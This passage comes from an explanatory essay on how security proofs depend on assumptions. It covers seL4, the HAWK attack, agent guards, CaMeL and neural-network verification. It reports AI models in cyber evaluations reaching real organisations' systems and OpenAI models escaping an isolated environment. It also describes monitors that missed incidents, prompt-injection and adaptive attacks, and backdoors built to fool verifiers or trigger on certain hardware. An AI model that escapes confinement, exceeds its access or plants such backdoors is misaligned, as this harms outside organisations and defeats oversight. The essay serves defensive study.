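- Domain hypotheses concern facts that nobody in the project controls, such as that the memory holding the guard's list doesn't change by itself.

The moral hazard that Murray and van Oorschot warn about is easy to miss because assuming a weaker attacker places no visible restriction on the operator. An environmental assumption usually does, such as requiring a feature to stay off, so somebody is likely to notice it. Separating the first two categories makes the hazard easier to spot.

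### What seL4's secrecy theorem says

The operating-system kernel seL4 is a useful case because its developers describe their assumptions unusually carefully, and one of them still turned out to be false. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, prove that the kernel can divide a computer into partitions and control which of them may pass information to which. (The first author is the same Murray who later wrote about the fine print of proofs.)

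This proof assumes a strong attacker who, once the system has started, controls and coordinates every program in every partition. The attacker knows the kernel's code and configuration and can run any instructions in those programs. The proof also assumes that the machine has a single processor, trusted hardware and physical protection.

The theorem compares two runs that start in states s and t. Write s ~p t if everything that partition p can read, or can learn from the kernel, is the same in both states. Let S be the set containing p and every partition that the policy allows to send information to p during the next n steps, directly or through others. Then:

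If s and t agree on the scheduler's data, and s ~q t for every q in S, then the states s′ and t′ reached after n steps satisfy s′ ~p t′.

Suppose information may flow from partition 1 to partition 2 but not back, and let p be partition 1. Partition 2 is not in S, so s and t can differ in any secret that only partition 2 holds. Partition 1 still ends up with the same contents in both runs, so the secret cannot have reached it.

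The theorem holds only if the initial set-up matches the policy and every interrupt except the timer's is off. Permissions that cross partition boundaries must also have spare copies, because deleting the last permission for an object deletes the object, which another partition could notice. Murray and colleagues hadn't explicitly considered this leak until the proof exposed it. They proved the theorem for an abstract specification, and a refinement proof extends it to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C.

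### A mark that the kernel never reads

Murray and colleagues also described a leak that their proof might not rule out. If someone adapted seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads, and forgot to clear them when switching partitions, one partition could leave a message in them for the next.

Within a month after they wrote this, Anna Lyons found such a channel on ARMv6, the platform that the existing proof covered, as Murray and van Oorschot report. ARM processors have two instructions, LDREX and STREX, that help programs share memory safely. LDREX sets a mark inside the processor, and STREX succeeds only if the mark is still there. The kernel didn't clear the mark when it switched partitions, so a program could in principle pass one bit to a program in the next partition by either setting the mark or not. The second program would read the bit by trying STREX.

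The model omits the mark because the kernel never used it. Situations that differ only in the mark are therefore the same state in the model, and a theorem that compares states does not cover the difference between them.

Formally, the fault falls under the assumption that the hardware is correct. That wording is a little misleading, because a buyer who read it would probably think of broken chips. The processor worked as its designers intended, but the description of it was incomplete.

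The seL4 team then searched for other leaks of this kind by stating and proving a secrecy property for a more detailed model of ARM's instructions, which Fox and Myreen had tested extensively against real processors. But a model derived from this one, which other researchers used for a separate isolation proof, misrepresents some instructions. ARM's manual gives their result only as "UNKNOWN" and allows it to vary from moment to moment, whereas the model always uses the same fixed value. One could therefore prove that such an instruction always returns the same result, which the manual does not guarantee. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that this harms the isolation proof, because the manual also forbids such values from revealing anything a program couldn't otherwise obtain. The same model can therefore be good enough for one theorem and wrong for another, and finding that out required studying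 about 7,000 lines of definitions.

### Rowhammer, Spectre and the missing clock

A successful Rowhammer attack changes memory without writing to it. Almost any theorem about a program depends on what is in memory, so such an attack can undermine claims about correctness as well as secrecy.

Spectre does more limited damage, because the registers and memory end up as the model predicts and only the cache holds a trace. An attacker can detect that trace by measuring how long later reads take, which breaks the assumption that attackers can observe only what the model contains. A proof that a program keeps a secret may therefore give little assurance in practice, though a proof that it computes the right answer can still hold.

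The attacker needs to measure time to exploit the trace, and Murray and van Oorschot note that almost all large proofs about information flow leave timing out. The models used in these proofs describe what each instruction does to registers and memory, but not how long it takes, which can depend on the caches and on what other programs have done to them. Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can fully rule out timing channels on modern commodity hardware, so the best option is to reduce how much information they carry, to a degree that depends on the risk.

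seL4 itself had a simple timing channel. Partitions take fixed turns, and a timer interrupt ends each turn, but the kernel ignores interrupts while it handles most requests. A partition that makes a long request just before its turn ends will delay the next one, which can treat the length of the delay as a message. The kernel could refuse requests near the end of each turn, at some cost in performance. The developers had added these fixed turns to make the secrecy proof possible, so a change that closed the channels in the model may have opened one outside it.

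It is debatable whether leaving out time is an example of the moral hazard. Murray and colleagues state the omission prominently and had technical reasons for it. But real attackers often have clocks, and someone who hears only that seL4 "enforces confidentiality" will not know that the proof gives little assurance against such attackers.

### How seL4 states its assumptions now

In the seL4 project's current documentation, *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions. Several concern code that the proof doesn't cover, including about 340 lines of assembly for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Others concern the hardware, the management of caches, and devices that can write directly to memory without going through the processor. Such devices must be absent or well behaved.

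The developers proved conditions that should make virtual memory, the mechanism that separates programs from each other, behave as it does in their model. The proof checker can't determine whether these are all the necessary conditions, so according to the page's entry on virtual memory, readers have to trust the developers on this.

The last assumption is that the model includes every channel through which information could leak. According to the page, "We know this not to be the case." The secrecy proof therefore shows only that secrets don't leak through the channels in the model. The proofs of correctness and integrity don't depend on this assumption.

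Further checks can also remove assumptions. In 2013, seL4's proof assumed that the compiler was correct, but on some architectures a tool now checks the compiled kernel against the C code. According to seL4's documentation, the remaining assumptions about low-level software could in theory be removed too, but some assumptions about the physical world will always remain. The guarantees also vary between machines. According to seL4's page on its proofs, some properties are unavailable on some platforms and configurations.

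### A signature scheme with half its expected strength

Two cases from 2026 show other ways assumptions can fail. Neither involved formally verified software, so they are not evidence of how often verified systems fail.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It lets the holder of a secret key sign messages so that anyone can check the signatures with a public key. *On the Quantum Security of HAWK* (Fehr and Huang, 2023) proved that an attacker who could forge HAWK's signatures could also solve a certain problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. This kind of proof, called a reduction, doesn't show that the lattice problem is hard, which remains an assumption.

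In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, the US standards agency NIST moved the digital signature scheme HAWK into the third round of its selection process (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). In July, Anthropic published a better attack on HAWK, which one researcher and the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had developed in about 60 hours. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that HAWK had by then survived two years of expert review.

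The attack works out a secret key from the public one, and roughly halves the effective size of the key. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, give these estimates of the number of basic operations it needs:

| Version | Previous estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | at most 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | at most 2¹⁸² |

Both attacks remain impractical, although the researchers recovered keys for the small version, HAWK-256, in a few hours on one server. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records that HAWK's designers withdrew it.

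The attack doesn't refute Fehr and Huang's theorem. Where the theorem applies, a faster way to forge signatures gives a faster way to solve the lattice problem, so the attack shows that the problem was easier than people had assumed. HAWK also gained some of its efficiency by going beyond what the proofs supported. Ducas, Postlethwaite and colleagues acknowledge in the original paper, *Hawk* (2022), that their reduction requires particular parameters and that HAWK's are more aggressive.

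Experts had some warning of the attack on HAWK. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Another person reached similar results in the same week as the announcement. NIST had encouraged more analysis of the mathematical problem behind HAWK, although it thought existing techniques did not seem to apply. According to Ducas, the attack shows a weakness in this design, not in the underlying mathematics, and does not affect the post-quantum schemes NIST has already standardised.

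A smaller claim about HAWK failed because the attacker may register a public key of their own choosing. HAWK's specification claimed some additional security properties whose definitions allow this. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refutes the claim, using the fact that HAWK's signature verification hardly checks the key.

Verified cryptographic code carries the same kind of risk. A complete proof that a library computes ML-KEM correctly would remain valid even if someone found a fast way to break ML-KEM, but the library would no longer protect anyone's messages. The agent prototypes that use cryptography, such as PunkGo and AgentKernel, also depend on hardness assumptions.

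### Isolation that did not exist

In the second case, an assumption about the environment was false from the start. Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities with exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access. In some exercises built by an outside company, it did have access, because of a misunderstanding between that company and Anthropic. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that neither knew about the open connection, and that in three incidents Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems.

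Anthropic found these incidents in July 2026 by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The review missed some runs with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic reported in September that it had then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The isolation had therefore failed at least once about six months before anyone noticed.

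At first, Anthropic mainly blamed the set-up, because the models had been told that they were in a simulation and seemed to believe it. In September, it revised this account, saying that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The tests deliberately left out the safeguards that normally block such attacks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

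Anthropic contrasts its incidents with one that OpenAI disclosed the same month, in which models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Checking the connections beforehand could have caught Anthropic's problem but not OpenAI's. The proofs about agent frameworks depend on effect exclusivity, which can fail in either way.

### Testing, monitoring and accepting

Environmental assumptions are the easiest to test. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that the model has no access may be false. For seL4, the operator can check the interrupt settings and the devices that write directly to memory, and Murray and colleagues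 suggest formally verifying the set-up. Testing a processor model against real chips also helps, but it mostly finds mistakes in the features that the model includes. Somebody has to look specifically for the features it omits, as Lyons did.

Some assumptions also need monitoring because settings can change after a test. Anthropic has built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But monitors depend on assumptions too. Anthropic also tried a different kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards. It would have missed the most worrying of the incidents because it treated as true the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated.

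Hardness assumptions are different because nobody can check them in advance or monitor them for failure. The only practical test is to try to break them, and years of failed attempts give some confidence but no proof. HAWK suggests that those years now count for less, because a serious new attempt can be made with about $100,000 of computing. Users can still leave a margin for error by choosing larger keys. They also have to accept some physical risks. seL4 gives the example of a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, which neither proofs nor ordinary tests can prevent.

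Even assumptions that are easy to check may go unchecked. Murray and van Oorschot observe that few people outside certification laboratories have an incentive to check assumptions.

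## What do missing features do to a security guarantee?

Some of a proof's assumptions exclude features that would have made the proof harder or impossible. For example, seL4's secrecy theorem assumes that device interrupts are off. Anyone who deploys such a system will probably want some of those features back.

Suppose the owner of the /work folder wants two AI agents to tidy it at the same time. The guard stores the path it is checking in a variable named `current`. After the check, it tells the operating system to delete whatever file `current` names. The first agent asks to delete /work/draft.txt, which passes. Before the deletion, the second agent asks to delete /home/thesis.txt, which replaces the first path in `current`. The guard then deletes the thesis. The theorem about the guard is still true, because it is about a model that handles one request at a time.

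A programmer can respond to this in three ways:

- Remove the feature. A lock makes the second agent wait until the guard has finished with the first. The theorem applies again, but the agents no longer work at the same time.
- Leave the feature outside the proof. The guard accepts requests from both agents, and the documentation mentions that the theorem assumes only one.
- Add the feature later as unproved code. A queue collects requests from both agents and feeds them to the guard one by one. The theorem covers the guard, but a fault in the queue could attach one agent's approval to the other agent's request.

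A system can combine these approaches. Agenra has both a lock and a compatibility mode for callbacks and other advanced features, which Shivakumar and colleagues support with extra checks in Python. Its strict mode rejects any rule that needs those checks. Unproved additions can introduce serious faults, as happened with Verdi's snapshots.

### What agent prototypes leave out

The prototypes' authors mention many of the missing features themselves.

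| Feature | Why a deployment needs it | What the authors leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent calls | Several agents or tools work at once | Shivakumar and colleagues: the proofs assume one call at a time |
| Rollback | A task fails halfway | Shivakumar and colleagues: nothing is undone, and a failed call still uses up its permission |
| Recovery | Work has to continue after a failure | Shivakumar and colleagues: the search for violations stops at a failed call |
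| Revocation | An owner withdraws a permission already granted | Zou and colleagues: common rules for this are future work |
| Several users | Organisations with different policies share agents | Zou and colleagues: no procedure for resolving conflicts |
| Policy authoring | Somebody has to write the rules | Shivakumar and colleagues: no study of how easily developers can do this |
| Protected updates | An attacker might replace the monitor itself | Zou and colleagues: signed copies of the kernel and checks at start-up are future work |

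These gaps differ in significance. Agenra's proofs depend on there being no concurrent calls, whereas AgentKernel has no machine-checked proofs yet, so its missing features are unfinished work.

The features also interact. If a user revokes a permission during a call, the system has to stop the call, let it finish, or undo it. That decision involves revocation, concurrency and rollback, so adding one of them to a verified core could mean redoing much of the proof.

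### Changes for the proof and changes that stop attacks

It would be useful to know whether the changes people make for a proof are the ones that improve security. Murray and van Oorschot approach this with two sets. P contains the code changes and restrictions on deployment that a proof needs. A contains the code changes and restrictions that stop real attacks in a particular environment. The sets could be related in several ways:

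- P = A. Every change made for the proof stops an attack, and no other changes are necessary. Murray and van Oorschot suspect that most researchers picture something close to this.
- P and A partly overlap. Some changes serve both purposes, some only help the proof, and some attacks remain because the formal model omits them.
- A is a proper subset of P. The system stops the real attacks, but its users also put up with restrictions that exist only for the proof.
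- P is a proper subset of A. Nothing is wasted, but attacks outside the model still work.
- P and A have nothing in common. The proof imposes costs and stops no attacks.

A change in P can also introduce a new vulnerability, as seL4's fixed turns for partitions may have done. One change can also remove one vulnerability and introduce another. For example, fixing a memory error can make a program's running time depend on a secret.

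These are thought experiments. Murray and van Oorschot have no data on how large the overlap usually is, and they list measuring it as an open question. The sets are still useful for thinking about a particular restriction. For example, Agenra's rule that a failed email still uses up the permission to send one looks like a missing feature, and it means the model doesn't have to represent refunds. But it also prevents an agent from sending an email twice when the mail tool wrongly reports a failure. The rule therefore plausibly belongs to both P and A.

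### Interrupts in seL4

An interrupt is a signal from a device, such as a network card, that makes the processor pause its current work and respond. An operating system normally passes this signal on to the device's driver. seL4 doesn't isolate one partition's interrupts from another's, so passing them on would let information leak between partitions. The secrecy theorem therefore requires the kernel not to deliver device interrupts, and drivers have to poll, or repeatedly check the device for new events.

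Murray and colleagues describe polling as typical for kernels designed to separate partitions. Slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute that developed seL4, list two further restrictions: devices may not access memory directly, and nobody may reconfigure the communication channels between partitions.

If hostile programs share a machine and must not exchange secrets, turning off interrupts belongs to both P and A. Murray and van Oorschot describe, in contrast, the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor. Trusted developers write all its components, so its designers care about isolating memory but not about a program deliberately signalling through interrupts. For this system, turning off interrupts belongs to P but not to A.

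The theorem as stated assumes that all device interrupts are off, so if users turn them on, it guarantees nothing, even about memory. A weaker theorem that covers only memory may be "hiding inside" the existing one, but when Murray and van Oorschot wrote in 2018, nobody had proved it or knew how much work it would take. Users can therefore lose the whole formal guarantee by restoring one missing feature, even if most of the reasoning behind the guarantee still applies.

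### A proof about a modified WireGuard

Researchers sometimes modify a system on paper and prove something about the modified version. WireGuard is a protocol for virtual private networks, which carry encrypted traffic between computers. Two computers first agree on a secret session key and then use it to encrypt data. A standard definition of security for the first stage requires that an attacker who is given either the real session key or a random one cannot tell which it is.

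WireGuard doesn't fit this definition, because its first encrypted data message also confirms the key. The attacker can tell whether the key is real by trying to decrypt that message with it. Dowling and Paterson therefore added a separate confirmation message to their description of the protocol in 2018 and proved the modified version secure.

Murray and van Oorschot ask what this proof means for the WireGuard that people use, and whether the extra message stops a real attack or is only there for convenience. They borrow Virgil Gligor's term "dangling proof", which describes a proof about a protocol that nobody has implemented, and suggest using it for proofs whose assumptions no deployed system meets. *New Computational Proof Results of WireGuard Protocol from Dowling and Paterson*, a message on WireGuard's mailing list, acknowledges that the change would not be feasible in the real protocol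 but still treats the proof as further confirmation of the design.

*A Mechanised Cryptographic Proof of the WireGuard Virtual Private Network Protocol* later largely settled the matter. It covers the entire protocol "as it is", including the data messages. It also proves resistance to key compromise impersonation, in which an attacker who has stolen a computer's long-term key impersonates someone else to that computer. Dowling and Paterson had left open whether the original protocol was vulnerable to this. The extra message therefore seems to belong to P but not to A, and a different proof technique made it unnecessary.

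### CaMeL: a plan that untrusted text cannot change

The trade-off between usefulness and guarantees is easiest to see in CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. Its guarantee comes from its design, not from a machine-checked proof, but like the verified prototypes, it uses ordinary code to limit the effects an AI model can have.

Suppose that a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file. CaMeL handles the request like this:

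1. A language model called the planner sees the user's request but not the file. It writes a short program: read the file, extract the amount and the account number, and send the money.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It reads the file and stores the text in a variable whose contents the planner never sees.
3. A second language model, which works in isolation, extracts the amount and the account number. The interpreter stores these in variables too.
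4. Before sending the money, the interpreter checks labels that record where each value came from and who may read it. If the payment breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

Hidden instructions in the file to email the user's contacts to a stranger have no effect, because the program has no step that sends email and the file can't add one. The file can still supply a false account number, so the values need labels.

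Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* how such labels combine. If {A, B, C} may read one document and {B, C, D} may read another, then only their intersection, {B, C}, may read anything derived from both. The guarantee assumes that the labels and policies are right and that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy, so it doesn't apply if, for instance, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's own description.

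AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, which seems reasonable for an agent that handles payments.

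The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes attacks whose only product is text. A poisoned document can still make the agent give its user a misleading summary, and the user may act on it. The paper also demonstrates two side channels in CaMeL, through which an outsider learns something about private data from how the program runs, such as whether it stops with an error, even though no step openly sends the data. It discusses a third channel, based on timing, which CaMeL's implementation mitigates.

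### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program before the agent has read anything. This works for paying a bill, but not if a shop's website turns out to require a login and a code sent by email, because those steps only appear after the planner has written the program.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as "Please log in first". They then tested ten defences, including Progent, which sets rules for each tool call and lets a language model update them, and DRIFT, which starts with a plan but can revise it. These are some of the results with the AI model GPT-4o:

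| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 27% | 1% |

CaMeL also scored zero on all three measures with the other three models in the main comparison. A monitor that refuses everything would get the same scores. CaMeL's guarantee still held on these tasks, but it did not help a user who needed them done.

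The zeros probably overstate the problem for everyday use, since Li and colleagues chose only tasks of the kind that CaMeL can't plan. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so the test provides little evidence about what an agent could do with some human help. It also provides little evidence about security against strong attackers because, as they acknowledge, their attacks are weak against the latest models.

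Writing policies also takes work. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports further tests on these tasks but leaves out CaMeL because it would need extensive policies for each group of tasks.

### What happens when the attacker adapts?

Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks, and Narisetty and colleagues argue that this makes them a poor guide to security. Twelve earlier defences, which mostly tried to make a model recognise or resist malicious text, had looked strong on fixed attacks. Other researchers then designed attacks for each defence, and these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

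Narisetty and colleagues tried something similar on Progent, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the average success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% without a defence to 4.2%. An attack designed to mislead the model that updates Progent's rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under standard attacks from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

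This is encouraging but weak evidence. The adapted attack did worse than the standard one, possibly because disguising the instruction also made the agent less likely to follow it. The researchers tested one defence and one small model, with eight user tasks in each of three groups. They also work for a company that builds products on this approach. They did not test CaMeL. Nor did they test an attack that uses only actions the agent already has permission to take, which may be the most important attack to try against a deterministic monitor because it breaks none of the monitor's rules.

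Even a monitor that withstood every such attack would leave a harder problem unsolved, which Narisetty and colleagues consider the deepest in this area. A user might tell an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. Text from a stranger then has to cause an action, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. The usual solution is to ask the user, which makes security depend on whether the user reads the question.

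### Approval by tired people

There is growing evidence that users often don't review an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. Without that setting, an agent could ask for approval hundreds of times in one session. In 31 reports, the approval requests were uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

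Frequent approval is a poor sign of trust, because some repeated approvals may come from habit or a need to keep the work going. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that time pressure, fatigue or too much information led people to give up reviewing what agents did.

Better questions would help, but the action on the screen may not contain the information the user needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes this point about multi-step tasks, where each step can look harmless. The value of an approval, even for one exact call as in Agenra, depends on how well the reviewer understands that call.

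*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways for agents to ask users for approval less often. An "always allow" button reduces fatigue but widens what the agent may do, which the user may not notice. Automatic approval inside a sandbox is safer if the sandbox is configured correctly. Asking only about risky actions could provide both security and few interruptions, but the paper found no product that does this.

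An organisation can at least measure whether its reviewers check what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also describes a test in which the organisation shows reviewers harmless proposals that contain a serious mistake, blocks the actions, and counts how many mistakes the reviewers notice. If the reviewers approve everything, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the policy says.

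### Fewer questions, with a guarantee

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, think comparisons such as 77% against 84% are unfair to systems like CaMeL. In practice, developers make ordinary agents ask a person for approval before taking consequential actions. The usual scores for protected agents count only tasks completed without such help, while the scores for unprotected agents in effect allow unlimited approvals.

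They propose counting approvals instead. An agent's approval load is the number of tool calls that need a person's approval, summed over the tasks it completes. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential call had a load of 48.2. Adding labels, and asking only when a call broke the policy, reduced the load to 32.4 with the same task completion rate. FIDES, a system similar to CaMeL, reduced it to 18.8.

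Their agent, Prudentia, knows the policies and tries to plan around them. With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 24.3% for the ordinary agent. It can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But a careless endorsement matters more than a careless approval, because the agent will then treat everything in the email as trustworthy.

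These figures come from runs without attacks, and the security results assume that a person would notice and stop a malicious action. Labels don't protect against an agent that misunderstands its task, so some approvals will still be necessary. But a person who has to answer 19 questions will probably read them more carefully than one who has to answer 48. If so, the guarantee makes the human reviewer, the unproved part of the system, more reliable.

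### When doing less is safer

A missing feature can also be an advantage. An agent with no way to send email can't leak a report by email, however many requests its user approves. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on a benchmark in which the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post. It never needed to read untrusted text to decide what to do, so it needed no approvals, and no attack succeeded. The seL4 documentation similarly defends seL4's assumptions as "not limitations or problems" but a short list of things to check.

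A research prototype does not need all the features of a product. Moon and Varshney verified an interface with only four kinds of action, which was enough to test their idea.

This defence works as long as people use a narrow system for narrow tasks. Someone who wants help with meeting requests and finds that CaMeL can't plan for them may give the same mailbox and calendar to an unrestricted agent, which CaMeL's guarantee would not cover.

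## What do proofs about neural networks leave out?

The proofs about the agent prototypes hold for any request the AI model makes, so they don't depend on predicting what it will do. Other researchers try to prove something about the model itself. They mostly study one weakness in smaller neural networks, such as image classifiers. A network can label a picture correctly and then mislabel a copy that a person can't tell from the original.

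A network that doesn't have this weakness around a given picture is locally robust there. Let N(x) be the label that the network N gives to the input x. Then N is locally robust at x, for a distance ε, if

N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a distance between two pictures. Two common choices are the largest change to any single pixel value and the straight-line distance, which combines the changes to all pixel values.

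Local robustness concerns a single input x, so a proof for one picture doesn't cover the next. The proof also doesn't show that the label is right, because a network that labels every picture "cat" is locally robust everywhere.

### Bounding and splitting

Nobody can test every x′, so a verifier calculates limits on the network's output. Suppose a tiny network has one input x, ranging from 0 to 1. Two neurons compute A = max(0, 2x − 1) and B = max(0, 1 − 2x), and the last layer computes y = 1.5 − A − B. The label stays the same as long as y is positive.

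A and B each lie between 0 and 1, so y is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too loose to settle whether the label can change, because it ignores the fact that A and B can't both be 1 for the same x. The verifier therefore splits the problem in two. If x is at most ½, A is 0, and if x is at least ½, B is 0. In both cases y is at least 0.5, so the label never changes.

The best tools still work by bounding and splitting, but with much tighter bounds than these (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Splitting takes a lot of computation because n neurons of this kind can require up to 2ⁿ cases.

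A verifier is sound if it never certifies a property that is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns no answer, but it is usually faster.

### When 10¹⁶ + 1 equals 10¹⁶

These definitions leave open what kind of arithmetic the network uses. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. A double-precision number has 53 binary digits, so above 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) it can't represent every whole number. The sum 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, and therefore:

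- (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0.
- (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

In exact arithmetic, both are 1. A network adds up thousands of numbers, and the verifier may add them in a different order.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find mislabelled pictures that a complete verifier, MIPVerify, had ruled out. They darkened a picture until MIPVerify could only just certify it. Then they found a second picture, within the permitted distance, that the network almost mislabelled, and changed its pixels at random by tiny amounts until rounding errors changed the label. They tried 32 pictures from each of two standard collections on five implementations of the same network calculations, and the attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Of those 82 successes, 32 involved a fast method of calculation with unusually large rounding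 errors.

Jia and Rinard had darkened the pictures to put them at the limit, so their result doesn't show how often ordinary pictures are affected. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) later reported similar failures for unaltered test pictures. Jia and Rinard also tried an incomplete verifier, CROWN. Its looser bounds kept it from certifying any of the darkened pictures, so this attack couldn't produce a false certification, but a network with specially chosen weights did.

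*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) also describes a network designed to deceive a verifier. One of its neurons adds 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and 1. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last and gets 1. MIPVerify's solvers got 0, so they treated part of the network as permanently switched off.

The researchers used this neuron to hide a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network shifts its answer to the next digit. MIPVerify checked changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and reported that the network was vulnerable on 4.38% of the test pictures, the same figure as for the original network without the backdoor. The true figure was 100%, because brightening that one pixel is enough to change the answer.

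Zombori and colleagues' defence is to change every weight at random by up to a billionth of its size, so that the two huge weights no longer cancel. This disables the backdoor about half the time, and otherwise MIPVerify can usually detect it (in one test, for 98.3% of the pictures). They expected that other numerical attacks would get around this defence.

### A backdoor that depends on the computer

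In that attack, the rounding error was in the verifier, so a more careful verifier would have avoided it. In 2025, Szász and colleagues planted backdoors that even a careful verifier can miss. Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that properties of the computer running the network, such as its precision or the order in which it adds numbers, trigger these backdoors.

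An attacker could exploit the sum above by building a neuron that computes (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ and making the network behave harmfully when that neuron outputs 0. The neuron outputs 0 on a computer that adds from left to right, and 1 on a computer that subtracts first. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic gets 1 and correctly proves that the network is safe in exact arithmetic, but the operator's computer may get 0 and trigger the harmful behaviour.

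*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) considers an attacker who uploads a manipulated model to a public site. The attacker wants the model to mislabel chosen inputs only on the powerful machines a company uses in production, and to behave normally on the machines where developers inspect it.

An operator could respond by fixing the exact configuration and verifying it. This may be more practical than it sounds. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that the order of addition on a graphics processor depends mostly on the software and the shape of the input rather than on chance timing. The exceptions in its experiments were some routines for unpacking compressed weights. But a proof about one configuration might no longer apply after a library update.

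### Leaving room for rounding

Murray, who also worked on seL4's secrecy proof, found false certificates from a certifier that was itself formally verified. This program, by Tobler and colleagues, uses a number L that limits how quickly the winning label's lead over a rival can shrink as the input changes. If the lead at x is m, the program certifies x when

m > L · ε.

With a lead of 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5, so the label cannot change. The certifier does this calculation exactly. It also overestimates L, which might leave enough margin to cover any rounding errors in the network.

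Certification seems to hold for three ordinarily trained image classifiers. Murray searched for certified test pictures with a differently labelled picture within the standard distance and found none. There were contradictions at distances of about a millionth, but these have little practical importance.

The result changes if an attacker chooses the weights. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, this makes almost no difference. But these networks use single-precision numbers, which are 1/16 apart near a million, so rounding errors can exceed the small differences that decide the label. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test pictures correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 pictures, and Murray found counterexamples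 to 24 of those certificates. After similar changes to the other two classifiers, counterexamples refuted 204 and 370 certificates. The search can miss counterexamples, so the real number of false certificates may be higher.

Murray fixes this by requiring m > L · ε + E, where E bounds the total effect of rounding on the lead for every input within ε of x. A Rocq proof covers the theory, but the program that applies it is unverified Python. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that each method both certified and labelled correctly. It uses the single-precision version of ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding.

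| Pictures | Murray's method, ignoring rounding | Murray's method, allowing for rounding | ERAN, allowing for rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.4% | 95.3% | 90.5% |
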